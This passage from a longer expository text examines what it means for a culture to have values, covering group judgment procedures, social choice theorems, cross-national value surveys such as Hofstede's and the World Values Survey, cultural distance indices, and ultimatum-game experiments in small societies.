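Evidence of such pressure would include exam papers, promotion rules, court judgments and what happens to people who ignore them. Only groups with their own institutions qualify, and these are roughly the groups that count as cultures on Patten's social lineage account. People born in 1990 don't qualify. A scattered diaspora might, to some extent, through its families and places of worship.

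The pressure need not match what members want. In the imaginary town where 55 of 100 brides would rather have chosen their own husbands, each family may go along with arranged marriage because it thinks all the others approve. The custom could then last even if few people privately supported it. List calls an attitude common if every member holds it and everyone knows that everyone holds it. Few large cultures can have many such attitudes, and approval of arranged marriage in this town would not be one.

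Schwartz measures the pressure mainly by averaging the values of the people under it. He reasons that a shared pressure pushes everyone the same way, while differences of temperament and personal history cancel out. That is plausible, but an average can also change for other reasons, for example because the population has aged. Separating the pressure from the average would require evidence from the institutions themselves, or from newcomers whose answers shift the longer they stay.

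Calling the pressure a value is also a stretch, since an exam that rewards memorising doesn't itself value anything. Schwartz uses the word because people justify their institutions by appealing to such ideals. In this sense, "Japanese culture values harmony" means that people in Japan accept harmony as a good reason for having an institution or running it a certain way. An observer could check this by listening to public arguments.

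### The judgment of a group that decides

List and the philosopher Philip Pettit argue that some groups have attitudes in a stronger sense, because they form judgments by a procedure and act on them. They start from cases where adding up the members' views gives an inconsistent result. Pettit's *Groups with Minds of Their Own* uses a case from the legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager, in which three judges hear an appeal. The appellant should get a retrial if the first trial used inadmissible evidence or if the police forced a confession.

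| | Was some of the evidence inadmissible? | Did the police force a confession? | Should there be a retrial? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | Yes | No | Yes |
| Judge B | No | Yes | Yes |
| Judge C | No | No | No |
| Majority | No | No | Yes |

Each judge is consistent, but a majority rejects each ground for a retrial and a majority also favours a retrial. This is called a discursive dilemma. If the court votes only on whether to hold a retrial, it orders one for which it can give no reason. If it votes on the two grounds and draws the conclusion from them, it refuses a retrial that two of its three judges support.

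Suppose the court votes on the grounds for a retrial, since it has to give reasons. Judge A now becomes convinced that the police forced the confession as well. Nobody has changed their mind about the retrial, but A and B now form a majority on that ground, so the court grants the retrial. The court's judgment on the retrial therefore depends on more than its members' judgments on it. Pettigrew (2022), in *Believing is said of groups in many ways*, gives a more extreme case. A hundred inspectors watch a batch of pencil sharpeners go through a hundred safety tests. Each inspector is convinced that the batch passed every test but one, and the exception is different for each inspector. No inspector believes the batch is safe, but 99 out of 100 accept each pass, and Pettigrew thinks it is right to say that the group believes the batch is safe.

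List and Pettit conclude that such groups really are agents. Moen (2023), in *Groups as fictional agents*, treats group agency as a fiction. One reason for doubt is that members can vote strategically. Judge A may still think the confession was voluntary but vote that the police forced it, because A wants the retrial. An observer who knows what A wants, and how A expects the others to vote, can then explain the ruling without attributing a mind to the court. Defenders of group agency usually answer that something counts as an agent if treating it as one gives better explanations and predictions. Lawyers do predict a court's rulings partly from its earlier ones.

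Whoever is right, the test for this kind of value is fairly demanding. The evidence would be minutes, rulings, a record of acting on them, and signs that the group notices and corrects its inconsistencies. Companies, churches and states can pass this test, but Italian culture can't, because Italians have no procedure for deciding what its values are. Some peoples do have councils that speak for them, but the judgment then belongs to the council, and members of the people may reject it.

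When a sentence names a nation, it is easy to overlook whether it describes most of the nation's people or only a few officials. Pettigrew compares the statement that in 1916 Russia believed Rasputin was evil with the statement that in 1917 Russia expected milder demands from Germany at the Brest-Litovsk peace talks. We naturally read the first as being about most Russians and the second as being about a few negotiators. Similarly, "Japan values harmony" might summarise a survey of the public or a ministry's policy paper.

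### A source of the members' own values

Rigoli and Lennon (2025), in *Cultural Incentive Learning*, ask instead how a culture gets its members to want things. They use terms from a mathematical theory of decisions that is also standard in machine learning. In this theory, a person has beliefs about what each action will lead to, and a reward function that scores the outcomes. For example, a child may score being in the kitchen at 0 and having a chocolate bar at 10, and believe that the fridge probably contains one. Rigoli and Lennon want to explain how a culture changes these scores, rather than how it teaches people where to find chocolate.

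They rely on two kinds of learning. In conditioned reinforcement, something neutral becomes desirable because it regularly comes before something good. In one experiment, rats saw a visual cue before they got sugar water. The researchers then put the rats off the sugar water by giving it to them with a chemical that made them sick. The rats still pressed a lever to see the cue, so they wanted it as more than a sign of food. The other kind of learning is imitation. In another study, plastic discs improved young children's performance only after the children had watched others receive some.

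Social arrangements affect both processes by determining what people are rewarded or punished for and whom they copy. A medieval French serf whose lord punished disobedience might come to value obedience for its own sake, and would probably copy other serfs more readily than nobles. When circumstances change, new rewards push people towards new values, while imitation holds them back because most people around them still have the old ones. Rigoli and Lennon suggest that this happened early in the Industrial Revolution, when a few English employers embraced innovation and many more stuck to the ways of the guilds.

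Rigoli and Lennon illustrate this theory with historical examples but don't test it, and at least one example has another explanation. After the Black Death killed about a third of Europe's people, labour was scarce, and peasants revolted more often. Rigoli and Lennon cite historians who think the peasants had come to covet freedom. But perhaps they had always wanted it and now saw a chance of getting it. In that case their beliefs about what revolt would achieve had changed, but not their values. Better evidence would come from following people after a change in circumstances to see whether they keep pursuing something when it no longer brings any other benefit, as the rats did with the cue.

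Any population that shares a set of rewards and models can be a source of values, so the serfs and lords of one village may count as two sources. A source can also produce values that its institutions oppose. If strict schools produce adults who prize freedom, the culture values obedience in Schwartz's sense and freedom in the sense that fits Rigoli and Lennon. Both statements would be true, even though they would appear to conflict if read separately.

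### Whether values drive what people do

People usually mention a culture's values to explain behaviour. Swidler (1986) argued in *Culture in Action* that this is mostly a mistake. She criticised the assumption, which she traced to Talcott Parsons and before him Max Weber, that culture affects action by shaping what people want.

One of Swidler's examples is the American debate over a "culture of poverty". The anthropologist Oscar Lewis wrote that slum children absorb, by the age of six or seven, values that leave them unable to use later opportunities. Yet in repeated surveys poor teenagers said that they valued education and meant to go to college. Swidler still thought culture mattered. She suggested that such a teenager, asked why he wasn't pursuing a middle-class career, might well answer "Who, me?" He may want that life but lack the manner and know-how it requires, and the ability to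 tell how well he is doing.

She therefore described culture as a "tool kit" of habits, skills, stories and rituals that people use to build what she called strategies of action, such as relying on relatives or selling one's skills in a market. Each strategy can serve many different goals. If the tool kit matters more than values, people whose circumstances change will keep their ways of acting and find new goals to suit them, whereas they would keep their goals and find new means if values mattered more.

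Swidler saw the second pattern in the history of Protestantism. Calvinists anxiously examined themselves for signs of salvation, and later Americans who had dropped the theology kept examining themselves for signs of success or mental health. One could object that self-examination, or the individualism behind it, is the value that lasted. She replied that people can use an individualistic way of acting for many ends, including building a community. Still, a historian could probably find cases where the goal persisted and the methods changed, and we can't tell from a few well-chosen examples which pattern is more common.

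She also accepted that beliefs sometimes govern action directly. In unsettled times, when people are learning a new way of life, they may share their property or dissolve their marriages because their doctrine requires it. In settled times people already know how to act, so professing ideals they don't follow causes them little trouble.

The sociologist Stephen Vaisey replied in *Motivation and Justification* (2009) with evidence about individuals. He used the National Study of Youth and Religion, which surveyed about 3,300 Americans aged 13 to 17 in 2002–03 and most of them again in 2005. The first survey asked how they would decide what to do if they were unsure what was right. The options were to do what made them happy, what would help them get ahead, what a parent or other adult advised, or what God or scripture said. In longer interviews, the teenagers generally couldn't explain a clear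 principle behind their moral judgments. But the option they had picked in the survey strongly predicted their later behaviour, such as cheating at school and volunteering.

Vaisey's explanation is that people recognise their moral intuitions more easily than they can state them. In his view, as *Testing Models of Cognition and Action* (Miles and colleagues, 2023) describes it, automatic thinking motivates most action, and people deliberate or justify themselves when a situation demands it. If so, asking interviewees for reasons mainly tests how well they can give them.

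Vaisey's design has an advantage over Swidler's examples because he recorded the outlook before the behaviour. But it is not an experiment, and a teenager's family or church might produce both the outlook and the behaviour. It also compares Americans with one another, so even if outlook drives their conduct, a difference between two countries' average values need not explain a difference in how their people behave. The tool kit might explain much of that difference, since a teenager who wants to do what God says will act differently depending on whether the people around her know how to run a soup kitchen or a pilgrimage.

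### From several values to one value function

A culture that has values in one of these senses doesn't necessarily have a value function, which gives each option a number. The numbers must at least put the options in order of preference, which is possible only if the culture's preferences are complete and transitive. They are complete if, for any two options, one is at least as good as the other. They are transitive if, whenever A is at least as good as B and B is at least as good as C, A is also at least as good as C. If the number of options is finite, these two conditions are enough to guarantee that numbers can represent the order.

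Institutional pressure can easily be incomplete. Schools may reward questioning while employers reward deference, and neither practice determines how much deference a little more questioning is worth. The learning that Rigoli and Lennon describe produces a separate reward function for each person, so someone has to combine these to get a single function for the culture.

Voting seems the natural way to derive a culture's values from those of its members. For example, a culture with three groups of equal size might have to decide whether to give priority to tradition, liberty or prosperity.

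| Group | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elders | Tradition | Liberty | Prosperity |
| Students | Liberty | Prosperity | Tradition |
| Merchants | Prosperity | Tradition | Liberty |

The elders and merchants prefer tradition to liberty, so tradition wins that vote by two to one. Liberty beats prosperity with the support of the elders and students, and prosperity beats tradition with the support of the students and merchants. Each group's ranking is consistent, but the majority's preferences form a cycle. No value function can represent them, because it would have to assign tradition a higher number than liberty, liberty a higher number than prosperity, and prosperity a higher number than tradition.

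If the culture votes between two of the options and then between the winner and the third, the third will win, so whoever sets the agenda can choose the result. List mentions the political scientist William Riker, who argued that for such reasons there is no "will of the people" apart from the procedure used to find it.

Whether majority voting produces a cycle depends on how people disagree. If everyone saw liberty as a compromise between tradition and prosperity, so that nobody ranked it last, majority voting on these three options could not produce a cycle. A culture whose members disagree in an orderly way may therefore have a majority ranking, but one can't assume in advance that a culture's disagreements are orderly.

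### What Arrow's theorem rules out

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that any voting rule that always produces a group ranking has to give up something most people would want from it. He considered rules that take each member's ranking of three or more options and return a complete and transitive ranking for the group. For any finite group of two or more people, no such rule meets all four of his conditions. The rule must work whatever rankings the members have. If everyone prefers A to B, the group must too. The group's ranking of A against B must depend only on how members rank those two. And there must be no dictator, a member whose preferences always become the group's.

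One sensible rule gives each group's first choice 2 points, its second choice 1 and its third choice 0. In the example, all three options get 3 points, which is a tie but not a cycle. If the students come to prefer tradition to prosperity, while still putting liberty first, tradition rises to 4 points, liberty stays at 3 and prosperity falls to 2. The rule fails here because the students' opinion of prosperity has moved tradition above liberty in the culture's ranking, although no group has changed its mind about tradition and liberty.

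Many people find this tolerable. The theorem allows groups to have rankings, but someone has to choose which condition to relax, and in the example that choice determines what the culture "prefers". Arrow also restricted the rule to using rankings, so it can't take into account that the elders may care desperately about tradition while the merchants hardly mind which option wins.

### Harsanyi's weighted sum

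The economist John Harsanyi used that extra information in a theorem of 1955. He assumed that each member, and also the group, chooses consistently among gambles, so that numbers can represent how strongly they prefer one option to another. He also assumed that the group is indifferent between two gambles whenever all its members are. It follows that the group's value function must be a weighted sum of the members' functions. With three members, or three groups whose members agree exactly, it has this form, apart from a constant that doesn't affect the ranking:

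V = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + w₃U₃

Each U is one group's score for an option, and each w is that group's weight. Suppose the groups score the three priorities from 0 to 10 as follows.

| Option | Elders | Students | Merchants | Total, equal weights | Total, students count double |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tradition | 10 | 0 | 8 | 18 | 18 |
| Liberty | 3 | 10 | 0 | 13 | 23 |
| Prosperity | 0 | 6 | 10 | 16 | 22 |

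These scores fit the rankings that produced the cycle, but adding them always gives an order. With equal weights, the order is tradition, prosperity, liberty. If the students' scores count double, the order is reversed.

The elders' 3 for liberty means that they would be just as happy with liberty for certain as with a 30 per cent chance of tradition and a 70 per cent chance of prosperity. But this only compares the elders' preferences with one another, so we can't learn from it whether they would suffer more from losing tradition than the students would from losing liberty. Multiplying all the elders' scores by a hundred wouldn't change any choice they would make. Scoring every group from 0 to 10 assumes that the distance between best and worst matters equally to each group. Harsanyi's theorem gives the form of the sum, but setting the weights requires comparing the strength of different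 people's preferences.

Harsanyi proposed that we imagine having an equal chance of being any member, which leads to equal weights. Anyone who imagines this still has to judge how bad it is to be an elder without tradition compared with a student without liberty, and an elder and a student may judge differently. The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 to the assumption that a group should treat gambles as an individual does. If two people need the same medicine equally and there is only one dose, a group may reasonably prefer tossing a coin to handing it to one of them, even though both procedures have the same weighted sum.

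The members could vote on the weights, but they would need a rule for that vote, which raises the same problem. In practice, governments set weights when they design constitutions, and researchers do so when they count every survey respondent equally. AI developers also set weights, perhaps without noticing, when they average many people's ratings to train a model. Equal weighting has much in its favour, but in a culture where nine in ten people are merchants, it gives merchants nine tenths of the weight. It also requires a list of members. Someone has to decide whether to include emigrants, small children and people who have recently married in, and Patten's account doesn't provide such a list because it treats membership as a matter of degree.

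## Measuring cultural values with surveys

Researchers who want to know what a culture values usually give the same questionnaire to people in many countries and treat each country's average answers as scores for its national culture. The best-known scores come from the Dutch psychologist Geert Hofstede, from Shalom Schwartz, and from the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel. All of them reduced a long questionnaire to a few dimensions, or scales on which a country can score higher or lower.

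### From one answer to a country score

Hofstede worked with surveys that IBM carried out among its staff around the world between 1967 and 1973. One question was how often employees were afraid to disagree with their managers, on a scale from 1 (very frequently) to 5 (very seldom). Imagine a technician who answers 2. Hofstede averaged such answers within each country and combined the average with two percentages, in an index he called power distance:

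Power distance = 135 − 25 × (average answer about fear) + (% whose manager decides before consulting staff) − (% who would prefer a manager who consults first)

The 135 only serves to put most countries between 0 and 100. Two imaginary countries might score as follows.

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer about fear | 2.6 | 3.6 |
| Manager decides before consulting | 50% | 30% |
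| Would prefer a manager who consults | 40% | 60% |
| Power distance | 80 | 15 |

With 100 respondents in Country A, the country's score would be a quarter of a point lower if the technician had ticked 3 instead of 2.

Hofstede took a high score to mean that less powerful people accept and expect an unequal distribution of power. Yet two of the score's three components describe what happens at work, and only the last covers what staff want. Suppose the average answer about fear is 2, 80 per cent of staff have managers who decide first, and 70 per cent would rather be consulted. The country then scores 95, although most of its staff don't like the arrangement.

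Hofstede relied more on statistics for his individualism scale. IBM had asked its staff to rate the importance of 14 work goals. He averaged these ratings by country and applied factor analysis, a technique for finding groups of questions whose averages rise and fall together. In countries where staff gave more weight to personal time and freedom, they tended to give less to training and good physical conditions. Hofstede interpreted this contrast as individualism, but one could object that people may want training for individualistic reasons.

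Schwartz started from a theory about the problems every society must solve, and wrote a questionnaire to fit it. His respondents, mostly schoolteachers and students, rated more than 50 values as guiding principles in their own lives, from −1 (opposed to my values) to 7 (of supreme importance). Some people give high ratings to everything, so Schwartz recommends subtracting each person's own average. If one teacher gives obedience a 6 and averages 5.5 over all the values, while another gives it a 4 and averages 3, the second cares more about obedience relative to other values. Schwartz then averaged the ratings by country and checked whether the values his theory groups together also rise and fall together among countries.

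The World Values Survey has interviewed nationally representative samples since 1981. Inglehart and Welzel drew two dimensions from ten of its indicators and used them as the axes of a map. *The interplay of migration and cultural similarity between countries* explains that one axis runs from traditional values, such as religion and deference to authority, to secular-rational ones. The other runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which include equality and a say in decisions. A respondent who says that God is very important in her life moves her country's point slightly towards the traditional end. The self-expression axis also includes whether people are happy and whether they have signed a petition, which aren't values but vary together with tolerance and trust.

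### Dimensions among countries and among people

Answers to Hofstede's questions about fear and managers are correlated across countries, but he did not find the same dimensions among individuals. Suppose that in one country 80 of 100 employees report fear and 80 say their manager decides alone, that in another country both figures are 20, and that within each country the two answers are unrelated. In the first country, 64 people then report both, which is 80 per cent of those who report fear, the same share as among all employees. In the second, 4 people report both, which is 20 per cent of those who report fear and again matches the share among all employees. Once we know where an employee works, her answer about fear does not help us predict her answer about her manager. Yet both averages are higher in the first country, perhaps because jobs are scarce there and staff put up with more.

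Concluding that the frightened employees are the ones with domineering managers would be an ecological fallacy, a mistaken inference from groups to individuals. An employee in the first country is still more likely to report fear than one in the second, but "power distance" isn't a trait that individual employees have more or less of.

Schwartz notes that people who value authority for themselves seldom value humility as well, yet in countries where the average rating of one is high, the average rating of the other tends to be high too. He argues that a hierarchy needs both, since some people have to give orders and others have to accept their place. This fits his view that culture is a latent pressure on people rather than a typical personality.

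The two levels need not differ this much. Fischer, Vauclair and colleagues (2010), in *Are individual-level and country-level value structures different?*, used data from 53 and 66 countries to map Schwartz's values twice, once by how ratings correlate across individuals and once by how they correlate across countries. When they fitted the maps onto each other as closely as possible, the two were substantially similar but not identical. Part of the mismatch arose from the small number of countries, since a map based on about 60 averages is less precise than one based on thousands of people.

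### IBM's staff and everyone else

The management scholar Brendan McSweeney criticised Hofstede's study in *Hofstede's Identification of National Cultural Differences and Their Consequences* (2002). Some of the national samples were tiny. In Pakistan, 37 people answered the first round and 70 the second. But McSweeney objected mainly to Hofstede's argument that, because IBM staff in similar jobs share a company culture and an occupational culture, any remaining differences between countries must be national. This argument assumes that IBM's culture is the same everywhere and that a few employees can represent a whole nation's culture.

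Hofstede (2002), in *Dimensions do not exist*, answered that he had measured differences between national cultures, not whole national cultures, and that any well-matched samples can show those differences. If one compares only Dutch and Pakistani salesmen at IBM, their job and employer can't explain why they answer differently. But matching people by job doesn't match them by their place in society. Around 1970, a job at a foreign computer company may have been fairly ordinary in the Netherlands and a sign of unusual education in Pakistan, in which case the survey compared typical Dutch people with untypical Pakistanis.

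Hofstede put more weight on evidence from outside IBM. In the early 1970s he gave some of the same questions to 362 managers from about 30 countries at a business school in Lausanne, and the main differences between countries appeared again. The managers all answered in English, so translation could not have caused the differences. He also compared his country scores with national income, inequality, aid budgets and other surveys. By 2001 he had counted more than 400 significant and independent correlations. He complained that McSweeney had ignored all of this evidence.

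The count is impressive but hard to judge without knowing how many comparisons researchers tried. Hofstede conceded that different replications confirm different dimensions. In *How Not to Do Cross Cultural Analysis*, McSweeney (2010) tested a case that Hofstede had used several times to show that the scores have predictive power, and found that the scores predicted nothing in that case.

Correlations with outside facts can also be fragile. Shapouri and Rafiee (2024), in *Ecological Threats and Cultural Systems*, recall a strong link between collectivism and a gene variant in 29 nations, which was no longer significant when other researchers extended the sample to more than 40 nations and included sub-Saharan Africa. In their own data on 188 countries and regions, a recent index of collectivism had a rank correlation of −0.80 with income per person. An index so closely tied to wealth will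 correlate with most things that wealth affects. The index also correlated at 0.65 with Hofstede's scores and 0.88 with a newer survey measure, so Hofstede's scale seems to have measured something real, though imprecisely.

Hofstede did not claim that his dimensions exist. He told new students that culture doesn't exist either, and that such concepts are justified only if they help explain and predict behaviour. By that standard, his individualism scale has done fairly well as a rough ordering of countries, though relying on a difference of a few points would be unwise.

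### When the same question measures different things

People often judge themselves against those around them. Somebody who says she is "very" loyal to her family probably means that she is more loyal than her neighbours. If everyone answers this way, a country where family loyalty is strong may have the same average score as one where it is weak. The psychologist Steven Heine and three colleagues demonstrated this reference-group effect in 2002. Experts agreed that East Asians were more collectivist than North Americans, but ordinary attitude scales didn't show it. The expected difference grew when the researchers changed the group people compared themselves with.

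The reference-group effect mostly hides differences and seldom creates them. It may be weaker for questions about what matters in life than for questions about one's own character. Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence differences in value priorities?*, examined values in three large sets of surveys and ruled out this effect and answering habits as explanations for their results.

Statisticians have a more general test, called measurement invariance. They assume that an answer depends on an underlying value roughly like this:

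answer = a + b × value + noise

Here *b* is how strongly the value affects the answer, and *a* is the part of the answer that comes from other reasons. To compare averages, researchers need both *a* and *b* to be the same in every country, but to compare how values relate to other things, they need only the same *b*. *a* can differ between countries if, for example, the police in one of them question people who sign petitions. Citizens there who care a great deal about having a say may sign very few, which would make their country's self-expression score too low.

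Many well-known scales fail this test when researchers apply it to dozens of countries. The political scientists José Alemán and Dwayne Woods found that the World Values Survey's scales were comparable only within a small set of advanced democracies. In *Is measurement invariance just a nonsense?* (2016), the sociologist Maksim Rudnev recalls that he had tried a similar test of the self-expression index, but the answers differed so much in structure that his models never produced a solution.

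Welzel thinks critics make too much of such failures. *Misconceptions of Measurement Equivalence* (Welzel and Inglehart, 2015) uses the example of "emancipative values", an index of support for freedom of choice and equal opportunities. Welzel and Inglehart argue that answers to its questions may not correlate at all among individuals, while the country averages are still strongly linked to other features of societies. They would judge an index mainly by those links.

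Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues (2023) also argue in *Non-invariance?* that a statistician who expects the correlation between two answers to be equal across countries may conclude that people understand the questions differently, when they only agree with them to different extents. Suppose 60 per cent of people in one country say yes to one question and 45 per cent to another. The highest possible correlation between the answers is 0.74. In a second country, where the figures are 95 and 80 per cent, the gap is the same but the highest possible correlation is 0.46, because so few people say no to either question.

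Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues (2023), in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research*, reply that existing statistical models for yes/no and other limited answers deal with this problem. They also object to the idea that an index can be valid even if its parts aren't correlated. Some indexes combine signs of a single underlying cause, and these should be correlated, as fever and cough are when both reflect an infection. Others combine parts that jointly make up the thing being measured, as income and education make up social standing, and a person can have one without the other. Welzel treats his index as the second kind, but Meuleman and colleagues say he hasn't justified this. Their most serious objection is that a strong link between an index and something like democracy is evidence for the index only if its scores are already comparable.

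If people in democracies sign petitions more freely, an index that includes petitions will correlate with democracy regardless of what people value. Welzel, Kruse and Brunkert (2023), in *Against the Mainstream*, responded with a mathematical proof that differing averages on closed scales are enough to produce non-invariance. The proof supports their claim that failing an invariance test doesn't prove that respondents misunderstood the questions. But it doesn't show that the scores are comparable, so a country's exact rank on such a scale deserves little trust. A large gap that appears on many differently worded questions is harder to dismiss.

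### Measuring the distance between two sets of answers

Country averages also hide how far people within a country disagree. On Hofstede's individualism scale, Brazil scores 38 and Turkey 37, and the two look alike on most of his other dimensions. But Brazilians vary more in their beliefs and values than Turks do, as Muthukrishna, Bell and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond western, educated, industrial, rich, and democratic (WEIRD) psychology*, point out. They propose comparing all the answers people give, with a measure that geneticists use for populations. Survey questions take the place of genes, and answers take the place of gene variants. The result is the cultural fixation index:

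CF_ST = (H_T − H_g) / H_T

H_T is the chance that two people drawn at random from both groups together give different answers. H_g is the same chance for two people from the same group.

Suppose two groups of equal size answer a yes/no question. Two thirds of the first group and one third of the second say yes. Overall, half say yes, so H_T is 1 − (0.5² + 0.5²) = 0.5. Within each group, H_g is 1 − ((2/3)² + (1/3)²) = 0.444. The index is (0.5 − 0.444) / 0.5, or 0.11.

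If two thirds of one group and one third of another, equally large group approve of something, a newspaper could truthfully report that most people in the first group approve and most in the second disapprove. Yet 89 per cent of the variation lies within the groups, and anyone who assumes that a member of the first group approves will be wrong one time in three. The index, which measures the share of variation between the groups, is only 0.11. It also doesn't rise in proportion to the gap. If five sixths of one group and one sixth of the other approve, the gap doubles but the index quadruples to 0.44.

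Small differences on single questions can add up. Suppose the answer to one question lets us guess which of two groups a person belongs to with 67 per cent accuracy. If we asked 25 such questions and the answers were unrelated, choosing the group that most of the person's answers pointed to would be right about 96 per cent of the time. Real answers are related, so 25 real questions would help less.

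Muthukrishna and colleagues applied the index to World Values Survey interviews with 170,247 people in 80 countries, conducted from 2005 to 2014. The table gives some of the distances they calculated.

| Country | Distance from the United States | Distance from China |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | 0.026 | 0.135 |
| Great Britain | 0.046 | 0.172 |
| Brazil | 0.072 | 0.159 |
| South Korea | 0.092 | 0.073 |
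| Colombia | 0.102 | 0.182 |
| Sweden | 0.115 | 0.186 |
| Japan | 0.115 | 0.118 |
| Turkey | 0.120 | 0.119 |
| China | 0.150 | – |
| Vietnam | 0.182 | 0.057 |
| Egypt | 0.234 | 0.186 |

Brazil and Turkey are nearly identical on Hofstede's scale, but on the index they are at clearly different distances from the United States. The index can also compare regions. The average distance between regions was 0.11 within India, 0.09 within the European Union, 0.05 within China and 0.01 within the United States. Regions of India differ from one another, on average, about as much as Japan differs from the United States.

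These numbers depend partly on how answers are grouped. To limit the effect of answering styles, Muthukrishna and colleagues merged "very important" with "rather important", and "not very" with "not at all". Two countries therefore look the same on a question if everyone in one finds family very important and everyone in the other finds it rather important. When they dropped half the questions at random, the distances from the United States still had a correlation of 0.95 with the originals, and those from China 0.87. This shows that no small set of questions drives the results, but not whether questions the survey never included would change them.

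Survey results may depend a good deal on the choice of questions. A country's cultural distance from the United States correlates with its scores on many standard psychological scales, including Hofstede's individualism (−0.51), while its distance from China has almost no correlation with individualism (−0.02). Muthukrishna and colleagues think this may be both because Americans are unusual and because psychologists, who are mostly Western, built scales for whatever struck them as different from home. Long-term orientation, a later addition to Hofstede's dimensions, correlates more strongly with distance from China (−0.55) than with distance from the United States (−0.23).

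The index also has a mathematical flaw, because disagreement within groups can lower it even when the groups have no answers in common. Desmet, Ortuño-Ortín and Wacziarg (2015), in *Culture, Ethnicity and Diversity*, illustrate this with a question that has four possible answers. In one society, 90 per cent of the first group choose b and 10 per cent choose a, while the second group does the opposite. The index is 0.64. In another society, the first group splits evenly between a and b, and the second between c and d. The index is only 0.33, although no member of one group agrees with any member of the other. The flaw seems to matter little in practice, since an alternative measure without it ranked the countries in their data almost identically.

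### How much variation lies between groups

Desmet and colleagues used surveys from 76 countries and found that 7.4 per cent of the variation in answers lay between countries and only 1.2 per cent between ethnic groups within a country. Nationality also accounted for little of the variance in answers in Hofstede's IBM data. McSweeney (2013) quotes Hofstede's own figure of 4.2 per cent and a later recalculation of 2 to 4 per cent.

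Fischer and Schwartz found more agreement than disagreement across countries about which values matter most. This general result held for three different questionnaires, answered by 41,968 teachers and students from 67 countries, 42,359 people from representative samples in 19 European countries, and 84,887 people from representative samples in 62 countries. They took it to refute strong claims that culture determines values. Only values related to conformity seemed to be good candidates for a culture's shared meanings.

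Noise in individual answers can make the share of variation between countries look too small. People misread questions or answer differently on a bad day, and these errors count as variation within a country. If half of the variation within countries in Desmet and colleagues' data were noise, removing it would raise the share between countries from 7.4 to about 14 per cent, and most of the variation would still be within countries.

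Differences between groups can also have large effects even when they account for only a small share of the variation in answers. Ethnic identity helped to predict answers to 43 per cent of the questions that Desmet and colleagues examined. Civil war was more likely in countries where ethnic groups differed more in their answers, but not in countries where people disagreed more overall. The published version, *Culture, Ethnicity, and Diversity* (Desmet, Ortuño-Ortín and Wacziarg, 2017), also reports worse provision of public goods where ethnicity and culture overlap.

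Researchers have since compared groups other than countries. *Cultural similarity among coreligionists within and between countries* (White, Muthukrishna and Norenzayan, 2021) measured cultural distances between religious groups among 243,118 people in 88 countries. People of the same religion resembled one another across borders, even when the researchers left out openly religious values. Denominations with a common history were also closer, much as Patten's lineage account would suggest. But a person's country predicted their answers better than their religion did.

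*Cultural Distance Between Subnational Regions is Associated With Higher Conflict*, a preprint from 2025, covers more than 260,000 people in 95 countries. It uses 54,600 statistical models to examine cultural distance between groups defined by region, ethnicity, religion, education, income and class. Only distance between regions was consistently linked to bad outcomes, including corruption, weaker democracy and a greater risk of civil conflict. Distance between ethnic groups mostly had no such link, which seems to contradict Desmet and colleagues. But if the ethnic groups that differ most also tend to live in different regions, both studies may have detected the same conflicts. Neither study can establish that cultural distance caused those conflicts, since civil war can also make regions more culturally different.

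Nearly all these studies group people by where they live now. In *Methodological concerns underlying a lack of evidence for cultural heterogeneity* (2024), Schimmelpfennig, Spicer and colleagues warn against equating country with culture, and ask how long respondents have lived in a country and at what age they arrived. If a common upbringing defines a culture, these are the right questions, and a sample of a country's residents will usually include people from several cultures.

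### What a distance leaves out

The distance between two countries does not show the direction in which they differ. Sweden and Colombia are about equally far from the United States, and about equally far from China, but the distance between them is 0.261, which is greater than the distance of either from the United States or China. To learn whether Sweden or Colombia puts more weight on religion or obedience, one has to look at the survey answers.

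An overall distance also gives every question equal weight, however much people care about the subject. According to *Religion and global cultural diversity*, countries differ five to ten times more in how much they emphasise religion than in how much they emphasise family, politics or work. Two countries could be close overall and still be divided over the matter for which their people would sacrifice most. The index can't show this because respondents don't have to say how much of one value they would give up for another.

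A country is no worse for being culturally far from the United States, which Muthukrishna and colleagues chose as a reference point because psychologists have studied Americans so heavily. A country's position on the Inglehart-Welzel map is easier to mistake for a measure of how good its values are. For example, *Cultural values and digital gap* says that the traditional and survival values of the map's African-Islamic countries usually don't lead to positive outcomes. Supporting that claim would take separate evidence about how people in those countries fare, and an argument about which outcomes are good.

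## Inferring a group's values from its members' behaviour

Real choices, unlike most surveys, often require people to give up some of one thing to get more of another. Many economists therefore prefer to infer what people value from what they do, and call the result "revealed preferences", following Paul Samuelson's work in the 1930s and 1940s. Observing behaviour also avoids some problems with questionnaires. For example, how much food a person gives away does not depend on how generous she thinks she is compared with her neighbours.

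### From a choice to a value

An observer can infer a person's values from a choice only by knowing or assuming something about the person's options, beliefs and how well they decide. Suppose a bride in the imaginary town marries the man her parents picked. If she could have refused without much trouble, she probably valued the match or her parents' approval. If she had no other suitor, or thought her parents would disown her for refusing, the wedding is weak evidence of what she wanted. She may also have panicked and made a choice she would not defend the next day.

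*Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people choose routes and activities, warns that an inferred value can reflect beliefs and constraints that the researcher left out. A researcher who doesn't know that the bride had only one suitor will infer that she strongly liked him. Economists often assume that people's beliefs match the real probabilities. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) calls this a strong assumption. It is especially risky in comparisons between cultures, because people in two places may want the same thing but expect different consequences from pursuing it.

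### Bargaining in fifteen small societies

In economic games, researchers set the options and payoffs, which removes some of this uncertainty. In the ultimatum game, one player receives a sum of money and offers part of it to another. If the second player accepts, both keep their shares; otherwise, neither gets anything. A second player who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, and a first player who knew this would offer as little as possible. University students usually offer an average of 40 to 45 per cent, and reject offers of 20 per cent about half the time.

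Henrich, Boyd and colleagues (2005), in *“Economic man” in cross-cultural perspective*, tested whether people elsewhere play the game as students do. Twelve field researchers ran it with 564 pairs of players in 15 small-scale societies of foragers, herders and farmers. Each pair played once for at least a day's local wages, and neither player learned who the other was.

Average offers ranged from 26 to 58 per cent. The Machiguenga were near the bottom. Their most common offer was 15 per cent, and responders rejected only one offer, although more than three quarters of the offers were below 30 per cent. The Hadza, who forage in Tanzania, rejected 24 per cent of all offers. The Au and Gnau of Papua New Guinea rejected offers above half nearly as often as offers below half, perhaps because accepting a large gift can put a person in the giver's debt.

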